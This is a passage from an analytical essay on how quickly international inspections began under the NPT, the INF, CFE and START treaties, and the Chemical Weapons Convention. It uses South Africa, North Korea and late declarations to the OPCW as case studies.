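Their main tool was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant concentrates the uranium-235 already in its feed into a smaller product, leaving behind depleted uranium, which contains less of it. The uranium-235 that went in should therefore equal the amount in the product and the depleted uranium, plus losses. Suppose a plant took in 100 kilograms of uranium-235 over its lifetime and its records show 60 in the product and 35 in the depleted uranium. The missing 5 could be in a hidden store, stuck in the pipes, or the result of careless weighing.

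The balances for both plants showed apparent discrepancies. A possible innocent explanation was that the Atomic Energy Corporation, which ran the plants, had carefully measured its valuable enriched product but had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, which it regarded as nearly worthless. The team therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on those measurements. South Africa first offered the operating records of the older plant, known as the pilot plant. The team thought this insufficient and obtained accounting records for both plants, figures for past imports, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The electricity figures were a useful check because the plant would have had to run longer or harder to make more enriched uranium in secret.

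This worked only because the records still existed. Comprehensive agreements require a state to keep records for five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). There were still gaps because the corporation would not identify its foreign suppliers of uranium and withheld the shipping documents.

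The team also asked to see places that were not on South Africa's list, including Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. There they saw a corrugated metal building with a concrete ramp on its floor, were told that the air force used it as a store and workshop, and took environmental samples. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete.

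### What the 1993 disclosure added

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made parts of a seventh. In the 1970s it had also dug two deep shafts at Vastrap for underground tests that never took place.

The IAEA's 1992 conclusion still held up surprisingly well. South Africa's government had ordered its nuclear weapons dismantled in February 1990, then melted down their uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The uranium was therefore part of the corporation's stock, and subject to safeguards, when the agreement with the IAEA took effect. The agreement required South Africa to supply an inventory of its nuclear material, which it had done, but not a history of what the material had been used for.

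According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the last of the weapons uranium left the state arms company, ARMSCOR, on 6 September 1991. That was eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT and ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. In the same period ARMSCOR finished decontaminating the buildings where it had made the weapons. Inspectors who arrived on the day of accession could have found bomb material still at ARMSCOR. South Africa used the time before safeguards took effect to clean up after a programme it had really ended, but a state that wanted to keep a hidden stock could have done much the same work in that time.

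The disclosure gave the IAEA access to ARMSCOR's dismantling records. With the help of weapons experts, the team compared them with the Atomic Energy Corporation's records and concluded that ARMSCOR had returned all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons. The team also visited the former weapons plants and checked identification numbers on surviving components against the logbooks. In July 1993 inspectors watched South Africa fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and concrete. Further work on the pilot plant's records reduced its discrepancy to a level that the team considered normal for data of that age.

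The disclosure also came after much of the evidence was gone. On 17 March 1993 the president ordered the destruction of the weapons documents, which was completed on 23 March, the day before his speech. No records existed of the natural and depleted uranium transferred to the programme. The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unexplained that September. Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor on the IAEA Board, later pointed out that the IAEA took nearly 18 years from the end of the programme to conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

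The comparison with North Korea is therefore weaker evidence about speed than the two gaps suggest. South Africa did most of its preparation before it joined, and the 68 days exclude the 16 months between the order to dismantle its weapons and accession. North Korea joined before preparing, when its main plants were still unfinished. South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed, and let them go wherever they asked. Starting early helped the team because the records and staff were still there, but it would have helped much less if the government had been hostile.

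### The case for leniency

Unlike North Korea, most late joiners had little or no nuclear material, and it is hard to see what inspectors would have done there. The IAEA (2025) lists small quantities protocols, the lighter arrangement for such states, for Timor-Leste, Equatorial Guinea and Somalia. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agreement with Sao Tome and Principe also came with one. A small foreign ministry understandably gives low priority to an agreement on material its country does not have. Sending inspectors to Andorra would also leave fewer available for enrichment plants.

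Having nothing to inspect is a good reason not to send inspectors, but a weaker reason to tolerate years without an agreement, because without one the IAEA has only the government's word for it. Before 1992, for example, the only North Korean facilities the IAEA officially knew of were a research reactor and a critical assembly. A small quantities protocol also removes much of the burden used to excuse the delay, since its text is standard and the duties under it are light.

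The European Union noted in 2026 that the IAEA can draw no safeguards conclusion for states that still have the original, lightest form of the protocol, which the Board decided to replace more than twenty years ago. These states have formally met the NPT's deadline, but the IAEA can say no more about them than about a state with no agreement.

Tolerance of missed deadlines also made it easier for North Korea to wait, because one more late state attracts little attention when dozens of harmless ones are years late. A better rule would have held every state to the deadline for the agreement and the declaration, which take little effort, and been lenient only about visits. Any late state known to have a reactor outside safeguards would then have stood out at once.

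### What institutions could do about it

The IAEA had little power over a state that was late in signing a safeguards agreement, because the Board's powers come from that agreement. This gives a government with something to hide a strong reason not to sign. The articles the Board used against North Korea in 1993 did not apply until the country's agreement took effect in April 1992. North Korea spent almost five years in breach of the treaty's deadline without a formal finding from the Board, then received one within a year of accepting inspections.

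Other parties criticized North Korea's lateness at IAEA meetings and especially at the 1990 NPT review conference. Fischer describes the criticism as mounting, but North Korea did not conclude an agreement until 1992.

Suppliers had more leverage. Moscow's offer of power reactors seems to have been enough to get North Korea into the treaty, and a seller can require a buyer to sign a safeguards agreement as well as join the treaty. The IAEA could also apply pressure by withholding technical assistance. The Board suspended this assistance, except for medical projects, in June 1994, two years into the inspection dispute and seven years after the original deadline. A majority would probably not have voted to suspend assistance over a late agreement in 1987, given how many other members were late.

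The Security Council could have acted at any time if it judged the situation a threat to international peace. In January 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and promised appropriate measures if the IAEA notified them of violations. After the IAEA did so, the Council voted on 11 May 1993 to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. A month later, one day before its withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. It agreed to normal inspection of the seven sites it had declared, but still kept inspectors out of the two suspected waste stores.

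## 1987–2026: missile and troop treaties with inspections within weeks

The United States and the Soviet Union had written the NPT's 18-month limit for other countries, but they gave themselves far less time when they agreed to inspect each other. On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections could begin 30 days after the treaty entered into force. Three later treaties set similarly short deadlines. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear equipment. START I (1991) cut the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and New START (2010) replaced START I.

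### The INF timetable

Neither government had to wait for the other's first declaration, because it came with the treaty. A memorandum, which formed part of the text, listed the missiles, launchers and sites each side had on 1 November 1987. The Reagan Library (1987) text of the treaty and its inspection protocol then sets these deadlines, counted from entry into force:

- **Day 1:** each side names its proposed inspectors and aircrew, on three lists of up to 200 people.
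- **Day 30:** each side has supplied updated data, correct as of entry into force, and the two have agreed on the inspectors' equipment. Baseline inspections may begin.
- **Day 90:** baseline inspections must be complete. Short-notice inspections follow, at first 20 a year.

The protocol left little room for delay over names. A government had 20 days to confirm the other side's visiting inspectors, and it could strike one off only for reasons such as a criminal offence or an earlier expulsion. (The drafters did slip slightly over visas, which were due 30 days after the lists arrived. A list delivered on day 1 could lawfully produce visas on day 31, a day after inspections could start.)

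The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and both sides supplied their updated data that day, a month early. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles at 130 sites and the United States declared 846 missiles at 31. Inspections began on 1 July and ended on 29 August, one day before the deadline, and each side visited all the sites the other had declared.

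The host country had little warning of which site would be inspected. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival at an airport such as Moscow's, and named the site between 4 and 48 hours after the team was due to land. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle at the site that was large enough to hold a listed item.

The baseline inspections checked whether each side's lists were correct, and their scope was fairly narrow. Inspectors did not enter missile factories, though from day 30 each side could watch the gates of one plant in the other's country. They also could not demand to see suspicious undeclared sites. To find unlisted missiles, each side relied mainly on its own satellites, which the treaty forbade the other to obstruct. Inspectors can finish within 60 days more easily when they know every site in advance.

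### Seven months of preparation

The 30 days also exclude most of the preparation. Almost seven months passed between signature and the first inspection, and on the day of signature the United States had nobody to carry out inspections. According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), Reagan ordered a new agency on 15 January 1988, the defence secretary created it eleven days later, and its first 40 staff arrived on 8 February. Many spoke Russian or had been military attachés in Moscow, and some had served in the missile units that the treaty would abolish.

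The agency rehearsed with mock inspections in the United States and Europe. In the spring it also chose and trained teams to escort Soviet visitors, and these teams joined the mock inspections in April and May, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By late June the agency had 20 inspection teams, eight of them already in Frankfurt and four in Japan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. The Soviet side held its own rehearsals, repaired living quarters for the Americans and put up new buildings for them at six sites where it would destroy missiles.

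Other countries also had to agree to the inspections. Three days after the treaty was signed, five NATO allies with American missiles on their soil did so in an agreement that Cambridge University Press lists as *Belgium-Federal Republic of Germany-Italy-Netherlands-United Kingdom-United States* (2017). The Soviet Union made separate agreements with Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

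Both governments could do all this without risking a missed deadline, because the treaty entered into force only when they exchanged ratification documents. Either could have delayed the exchange until its inspectors were ready.

### The CFE Treaty and its unfinished ratifications

Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the baseline inspection period began as soon as the treaty entered into force and lasted 120 days, but updated data were not due until day 30. Inspectors would therefore have to work from the figures supplied at signature for up to a month. During a rehearsal in Germany in October 1991, an American escort officer found that those figures were already wrong because the Gulf War and troop withdrawals had changed the forces so much. *Eastern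 Mock Inspections*, also from the Federation, reports that escorts expected to spend the first days of the baseline period explaining the differences.

Ratification was the larger problem because the Soviet Union had broken up and its successors had to join separately. By July 1992, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had not ratified. On 10 July, all 29 states agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from 17 July. A British minister told Parliament that many of them did not want a few slow members to hold it up any longer (Hansard 1992). The treaty entered into force definitively on 9 November, 115 days into the 120-day baseline period. Without provisional application, inspectors would have had no right to visit before then.

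Canada's inspectors were due in Russia on 17 July. The Americans gave notice that day and planned to land the next, because the two allies disagreed about whether inspectors could arrive on 17 July or only give notice. NATO had to fit 251 inspections into the period, and the protocol allowed no more than two teams in a country at once. A NATO committee therefore gave each member three-day slots in particular countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some small members did not want to pay for an inspectorate, so they gave their slots to the United States in return for places on its teams. The United States carried out 44 inspections and received 23, while Britain carried out 21 and received seven.

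Inspectors who arrived promptly did not always get full access. On 5 August, Russian escorts at an artillery brigade in Shuya gave an American team a site diagram that left out some of the shared areas, then refused to let the team into those areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access* notes that the two sides had already argued over a diagram at a mock inspection, so the problem was known but had not been solved.

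### START I and the inspections before entry into force

START I took much longer to enter into force. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of the signature on 31 July 1991, leaving nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four had to ratify the treaty, and the last obstacle remained until Ukraine joined the NPT in November 1994. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994.

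When the two original parties signed the treaty, they also signed side agreements to exchange inspectors' names and site diagrams early and to hold early "exhibitions", at which each side displayed its missiles and bombers so that the other could measure them and recognise them later. The diagrams were due 30 days after signature, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The exhibitions were due within 240 days, according to the Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Willford dates them to between September 1991 and February 1992, so inspectors were measuring weapons almost three years before the treaty was in force. The director of the American inspection agency said at a Pentagon briefing, reproduced by LegiStorm, that the treaty's joint commission also started work early.

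The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required the full data within 30 days after START I entered into force. Baseline inspections were to run from day 45 to day 165. But on 3 February 1995, 15 days after that period began, the five parties signed the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 28* (1995), which moved it to days 85 to 205. The agreement gives no reason beyond improving the protocol's "viability and effectiveness". It also delayed the first counts of warheads on individual missiles until day 205, so the most sensitive inspections came after the baseline ones. The Americans carried out their first baseline inspection on 2 March, at a bomber base in Ukraine. By the end of June they had carried out 73 and received 36. Russia and the United States postponed one because the site was too close to the fighting in Chechnya.

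The parties could move a deadline by 40 days without renegotiating the treaty, which seems a sensible power. It worked here because all five agreed. Ukraine and the United States disagreed about a different date at Pavlohrad, a Ukrainian missile factory where American monitors had arrived on 12 January with some 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies. Ukraine said production there had stopped in 1992, so the treaty required the monitoring to end by 31 May 1995. The Americans thought the same paragraph gave them longer. After a summit, President Clinton accepted Ukraine's date in return for occasional inspections of the plant.

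### New START, and where the treaties stand in 2026

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Data were due within 45 days and inspections could begin after 60, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. The treaty had no separate baseline period because the United States already had baseline data on Russian sites from 15 years of START I, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. START I had expired on 5 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces for the 16 months until 6 April 2011.

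| | INF | CFE | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 8 December 1987 | 19 November 1990 | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| Start of the clock | 1 June 1988 | 17 July 1992 (provisional) | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 |
| Updated data due | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Inspections allowed from | Day 30 | First day | Day 85 (originally 45) | Day 60 |
| Baseline period | 60 days | 120 days | 120 days | None |
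| From signature to inspections | 7 months | 20 months | 43 months | 12 months at the earliest |

No inspections now take place in Russia under any of the four treaties. INF inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, after the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it in response. New START was due to last ten years, but the parties extended it by five in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

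### Why inspections could start so soon

The clearest difference from the NPT is that these treaties contained their own inspection rules, so no member could stall over a separate agreement as North Korea had. The lists of sites mattered nearly as much, because an inspector with a list and a diagram can leave as soon as the visa arrives. Outdated lists and disputed diagrams caused a lot of confusion in the early CFE inspections.

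Having few parties helped mainly before entry into force. Two governments brought the INF Treaty into force in less than six months, while five took more than three years over START I, though much of that delay was due to the collapse of the Soviet Union. After entry into force, the CFE Treaty started inspections the fastest of the four despite having 29 parties, helped by an alliance that could plan its members' inspections and by about 100 mock inspections beforehand.

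Each side also wanted access for its own inspectors, so a Soviet official who delayed the Americans at Moscow airport could expect Soviet teams to be delayed in Washington. A state under IAEA inspection has no inspectors of its own to send in return, so it doesn't risk this kind of retaliation by stalling.

### States that join one by one

By the time its fiftieth member joins, a standing agency has trained inspectors and tested equipment, which the Americans lacked in 1988. The OPCW also had years to prepare before the CWC took effect.

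The agency may still have too few people. The Americans had 20 teams for the 130 Soviet sites. An agency with five teams working at the same pace would need about eight months to inspect that many sites, and longer if two such countries joined at the same time. A 90-day deadline would then bind the new member, but the agency could not meet it.

The list of sites is harder to reproduce in a treaty open to all states. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other's list before accepting the treaty, but a state that accedes later to an open treaty can usually join first and declare its sites afterwards. The treaty could instead require a state to provide the list, site diagrams and inspectors' visas before the depositary accepts its instrument of accession. Inspections within 30 days would then be realistic for declared sites. However, a disorganised government would stay outside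 the treaty for longer, without inspections, and a government with something to hide could use the paperwork as an excuse not to join.

Bosnia offers a rough test of a short deadline without much preparation. On 26 January 1996, after the war there, the parties agreed to 120 days of baseline inspections at military sites, starting on 1 March. They were not ready, and inspections began on 11 March. After a week of difficulties, the parties decided to count the first inspections as training. Even so, Willford reports that teams under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had inspected 86 sites by 28 June, the last day of the original period. Experienced foreigners led the teams, which probably kept the inspections on schedule. But Bosnia also had 60,000 foreign peacekeepers, and few governments will be under that kind of pressure when they join an arms control treaty.

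## 1992–2026: the Chemical Weapons Convention's 30 days

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives a new member about two months to declare its chemical weapons and chemical industry, and inspectors may visit the weapons right afterwards. The missile treaties set similar deadlines, but only for governments that had already seen each other's lists of sites.

The two months consist of two 30-day periods. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXI*, the convention binds a later joiner from the 30th day after that state deposits its ratification or accession. Article III then gives the state 30 days to submit its declarations. A state that deposits on 1 January 2027 becomes a party on 31 January and must declare by 2 March. Under the NPT, a state joining on the same day would have until 1 July 2028 just to bring its safeguards agreement into force.

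The convention's first 87 members all became parties on 29 April 1997, however recently they had ratified. South Korea deposited on 28 April and had until 29 May to declare. Cuba deposited one day after South Korea, so it counted as a later joiner and had until 28 June. (The dates of deposit come from Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.)

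### What a state must declare

Every member must make an initial declaration under Article III, even if it has never had a chemical weapon. A state has to list its own weapons, production plants and laboratories, any weapons on its territory that belong to another country, and any equipment for making chemical weapons that it has bought, sold or given away since 1946. It must also include a general plan for destroying what it has. The convention exempts weapons that a state buried on its territory before 1977 and has left there, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985.

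A state must also declare old munitions on its soil and any that it abandoned in another country after 1925. This part of the declaration can lead to decades of work. In 2025 inspectors made 14 visits to facilities for abandoned weapons, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), which discusses the weapons that Japan left in China.

Article VI covers civilian chemistry, and its declarations are much bulkier. The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out what a state must report for each:

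- **Schedule 1** contains warfare agents and their immediate ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. The state gives the precise location and a detailed technical description of each facility allowed to make them.
- **Schedule 2** contains important ingredients that have some commercial use. The state declares each plant site that handled more than a threshold amount in any of the past three years, or expects to in the next. Depending on the chemical, the threshold is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne.
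- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, some of which armies have used as weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes a year, and the state reports little more than the plant's name, location and main activities.
- **Other chemical plants** make organic chemicals that are on none of the lists. A site counts if it made more than 200 tonnes in the previous year, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

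For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, the state also reports national totals, including imports and exports by country, and any plant that has made them for weapons since 1946.

Both halves are due on the same day, although they require very different preparation. A government can order its own army to count shells, but it has to work out which private companies to ask about their chemicals, and it may need a new law to make them answer. The convention lets a state that has administrative trouble compiling its list of other chemical plants ask the OPCW's staff for help, but it gives the state no extra time.

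After their first declaration, states with relevant industry make annual declarations. Tanzman and Kellman point out that a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical industry may never have to make another declaration.

### Why inspectors need no separate agreement

The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which negotiators considered in Geneva that August, required each state to give access to its weapons "immediately after the declaration". The final convention kept this rule. Once it has given access, the state may move the weapons only to a plant that will destroy them. A government agrees to these terms when it joins, so the OPCW does not have to negotiate anything further before sending inspectors.

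The convention also provides for a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections will work at a particular site. Inspectors use their first visit to help prepare it, so it does not delay inspections. The agreement is also fairly technical, and the two sides can revise it while inspections continue. In February 2026, for example, the OPCW's staff sent the Executive Council changes to the arrangement for an Australian defence laboratory in Melbourne.

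The rules on approving inspectors also allow little delay. The OPCW sends each member a list of its inspectors, and the government has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. If it does not reply in that time, it has accepted them all.

A state can still delay routine inspections by not submitting its declaration. Inspectors gain the right of access to its weapons stores only after the declaration, and they can hardly plan routine visits to sites they don't know about.

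### First inspections by level of risk

The Verification Annex sends inspectors to the most dangerous places first.

| What the state declares | First inspection | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores | Promptly after the declaration | Within 180 days of the convention binding the state |
| Weapons production plants | Between day 90 and day 120 after the convention binds the state | Within 180 days |
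| Schedule 1 facilities | Promptly after the declaration | Within 180 days |
| Schedule 2 plant sites | Preferably by April 2000; for sites declared later, within a year | Within 90 days of the first inspection, unless both sides agree they need none |
| Schedule 3 plant sites | No fixed date; random selection | Only if the state asks for one |
| Other chemical plants | From April 2000; random selection | Only if the state asks for one |

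In the 2027 example, inspectors could reach the weapons stores early in March, about two months after the state joined. For a new NPT member that uses all the time allowed, the equivalent wait is about 20 months.

Inspections start later at production plants than at weapons stores, although a plant that can make nerve agent is at least as alarming as a store of old shells. The reason seems to be another deadline. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), work at these plants must stop as soon as the convention takes effect, and the state must close them within 90 days. The inspectors therefore arrive when there is a closure to check. But this leaves the owners alone with the equipment for three months, which is long enough to remove evidence of what they made there and how much.

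The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the most lenient rules for other chemical plants. States had to list these plants within the usual 30 days, but inspections were to begin only in the fourth year after the convention entered into force, unless the members decided otherwise. In the third year the OPCW's director-general had to report on experience with the industry rules, and the members could then decide how to divide inspections between the plants working with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine and the rest. The delay gave the new OPCW time to learn by inspecting a smaller number of riskier sites.

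Even now, an inspection of one of these plants lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the host gets at least 120 hours' notice. The combined number of inspections at a state's Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants is also limited each year to three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive no more than 20, or an average of one visit per site every 50 years. Inspections this rare may deter a company from lying about its business, but they cannot establish much about the industry as a whole.

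The phasing followed a single timetable for all members, with the fourth year beginning on 29 April 2000 regardless of when a state joined. A state that joined in 1999 had a few months before its ordinary chemical plants could be selected for inspection, and a state that joins today has no such period.

States that joined early also had more time to destroy their weapons. According to SIPRI, states had ten years from April 1997 to do so, with an extension of up to five years in exceptional cases. The same deadline applied to states that joined later, so Libya, which joined in 2004, had little more than three years. A state that joins after the deadline must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, on a schedule it works out with the OPCW.

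### Challenge inspections from the first day

One member may request a challenge inspection in another from the day the convention binds both of them. For a state that joins later, that day comes 30 days after it deposits its instrument of ratification or accession, a month before its declaration is due. In principle, inspectors could visit a suspected weapons store before the state had declared whether it had chemical weapons.

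The procedure is also fast. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, and three quarters of its members must vote to do so. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. According to SIPRI, the state may not refuse the inspection or improperly restrict the inspectors' access.

A CWC member that fails to submit its declaration can still be inspected wherever another member has grounds for suspicion. In principle, this closes the gap that North Korea used under the NPT.

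No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused government may respond with one of its own. Some members were also wary of these inspections from the start. When China ratified in April 1997, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of the verification rules that endangered its sovereignty and security. Governments with suspicions have preferred to ask questions. On 5 March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a milder procedure in the same article to seek clarification from Russia, and the OPCW forwarded their request that day. A new member that declares nothing can therefore legally face an early inspection, but so far this has been unlikely in practice.

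### Four years of preparation

The short deadline followed a long period of preparation. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and under Article XXI it could not enter into force until at least two years after that date and 180 days after the 65th ratification.

The two-year minimum had no effect because only 20 states had ratified by the time it ended. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which set the starting date at 29 April 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia, which had the largest stocks, was among the 65. Unlike START I, the CWC did not require any particular country's ratification, so no single government could delay its start.

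The signatories used the four years to build the organisation that would carry out the inspections. The negotiators had included with their 1992 draft a text setting up a Preparatory Commission, which began work in The Hague in February 1993. It prepared inspection procedures, chose equipment and planned recruitment. The 180 days probably helped most with recruitment, since employing a large inspectorate for a treaty that might not start for years would have been wasteful. The first group of inspectors trained in early 1997, and inspections began in June, within weeks of the first declarations.

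A fixed date also led governments to join sooner. SIPRI counted 74 ratifications on 15 April 1997. Thirteen more states deposited theirs in the two weeks before the convention took effect, including China and the United States, both on 25 April. The first members would take the early decisions about the OPCW, and only citizens of member states could work as its inspectors. Russia ratified in November.

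The states that rushed to join on time left themselves very little time to declare. The United States became a party four days after it deposited its ratification, and its declarations were due a month later. However, it had signed in January 1993, so it had more than four years to prepare.

### How late the declarations were

The American government declared its own weapons in 1997 but not its chemical industry. Companies had no legal duty to supply the information until Congress passed an implementing law in October 1998. The detailed regulations followed at the end of 1999, and the industry declaration reached The Hague in the spring of 2000, about three years late.

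Until then the OPCW had no list of American plants to inspect, so all its routine industry inspections took place in other countries. Governments in Europe and Asia complained that their companies had to admit foreign inspectors while American competitors did not. The complaint was reasonable, because each company had accepted the cost and the risk to its trade secrets on the understanding that its rivals would do the same, and the United States had helped to write the rules.

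Declarations submitted on time were not always accurate either. The Arms Control Association reports that members began to submit more precise industry declarations in 2002, and that several declared relevant activities for the first time. Some earlier declarations must therefore have been incomplete, which no one could have learned by counting the declarations received.

The backlog eventually shrank. By early 2013, 180 of the 188 members had made their initial declarations. By the end of 2024 only Tonga had not, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), which covers industry declarations under Article VI. The next report of the same title (2025) shows that Tonga's declaration, due on 28 July 2003, was still missing on 31 May 2025, almost 22 years later.

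There is no sign that Tonga is hiding anything, and its declaration would probably be very short. The OPCW can name Tonga only because every member has to make an initial declaration, even if it has nothing to report. A state with no relevant activity need not submit an annual declaration, so when a state sends nothing, the OPCW can't tell whether it has nothing to declare or is late. In 2025 the OPCW had to write to eight states that had declared activities the year before and had since sent nothing.

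The OPCW has published a longer record for annual declarations, giving the number of late states for each year from 1997. An average of about 35 states a year were late up to 2012, compared with about 18 from 2013 to 2023. The highest number was 48, in 2003.

The cause of the improvement is not obvious. In November 2007 the Executive Council asked members to declare on time, and to warn the OPCW early if they expected difficulties. For each of the following five years, between 34 and 44 states were late, which was no better than before. The number fell only with the declarations for 2013. The request for warnings has had even less effect. Of the 14 states that were late with their declarations for 2024, only Denmark had given notice.

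The OPCW counts a state as punctual if it submits at least part of its declaration by the deadline, so the published figures slightly overstate punctuality. On that basis, 69 of the 83 states that had declared activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025 were on time. OPCW (2026) reports that 66 states with activities to declare were punctual for the 31 March 2026 deadline.

### Is a short deadline better if states miss it?

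The CWC gave members about two months and the NPT up to 18, and many members of each treaty missed the deadline. A longer deadline would not have helped with the most serious delays. With 18 months from April 1997 to declare its industry, the United States would still have been about a year and a half late. Tonga would have missed any deadline a treaty could plausibly set.

Ten of the 14 late declarations for 2024 arrived within 30 days of the deadline, and Belgium's was only one day late. If the punctual states had not slowed down as well, another month would have reduced the number of late states to four, and the OPCW could have concentrated on those. But about a third of the punctual states submitted at least part of their declaration in the last four days, which suggests that many governments work to whatever deadline they are given.

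Tanzman and Kellman give the strongest reason to worry about widespread lateness. Each member reports its trade in certain chemicals country by country, so the OPCW can compare the two sides of a sale. If one state reports sending 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to a neighbour that reports receiving 30, the missing 20 tonnes stand out when everyone else's figures are in and match. If dozens of declarations are late or careless, there are mismatches everywhere, and the evidence of a real violation could be "lost in the noise". A deadline that most states cannot meet has this effect, much as the NPT's many late members made North Korea's delay less noticeable.

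Even so, the short deadline seems better, because other members can start asking about a problem after two months instead of a year and a half. More importantly, a late state under the CWC remains subject to challenge inspection, even if other members are reluctant to request one.

The records of two countries that belong to both treaties support this view. By the end of 2024, small ministries in Equatorial Guinea and Somalia had made their countries' initial declarations to the OPCW, but the same ministries had not brought safeguards agreements into force, decades after the NPT's deadline. The comparison is rough, because a declaration is simpler than an international agreement and the OPCW's staff had pressed late members for years. But that simplicity is part of the case for asking a new member to make a declaration first.

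The CWC's drafters could have avoided much of the trouble by setting a separate deadline for industry declarations. Thirty days is a reasonable time for declaring weapons but too short for collecting figures from hundreds of companies. The convention allowed inspections of most chemical plants to wait, for three years in the case of the least dangerous, so requiring the list of those plants in the first month gained little. An industry deadline of six months or a year would have delayed few inspections. The drafters could also have required a state to pass its implementing law before depositing its ratification. That would have dealt with the American problem, but the United States would then have missed the start in April 1997.

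## 1997–2021: timetables in the Additional Protocol and later nuclear treaties

The IAEA's main reform of the 1990s, the Additional Protocol, dealt with what inspectors could see rather than how soon they arrived. It is a second agreement with the IAEA that a state adds to its safeguards agreement, and it covers places that may hold no nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the reform to a review that began in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997.

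The NPT does not require a Protocol, so it sets no deadline for concluding one. Under the model's Article 17, a Protocol takes effect either on signature or when the state confirms that it has met its domestic requirements. South Africa's took effect on the day it signed, in September 2002. The United States took more than ten years after signing to bring its Protocol into force, Thailand took 12 and Benin took 14. At the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 144 states had Protocols in force and another 12 had signed Protocols that were not in force.

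### 180 days for the expanded declaration

Once the Protocol is in force, the state has 180 days to submit an expanded declaration. The declaration must describe every building on each nuclear site and include a map. It must also cover uranium mines, the manufacture of specialised nuclear equipment, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and the state's plans for the next ten years. The initial report under a safeguards agreement is due much sooner, but it covers only nuclear material, which a government usually tracks already. For the expanded declaration, officials may have to question universities and private manufacturers that have never dealt with the IAEA.

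The 180-day deadline was already in the first draft, which the IAEA's staff presented in May 1996, and Rosenthal and colleagues do not list it among the major issues in the talks. The negotiators did extend the deadline for yearly updates, from 31 March to 15 May. A state with nothing new to report must still confirm this in writing, so the IAEA avoids the OPCW's problem of interpreting a missing annual declaration.

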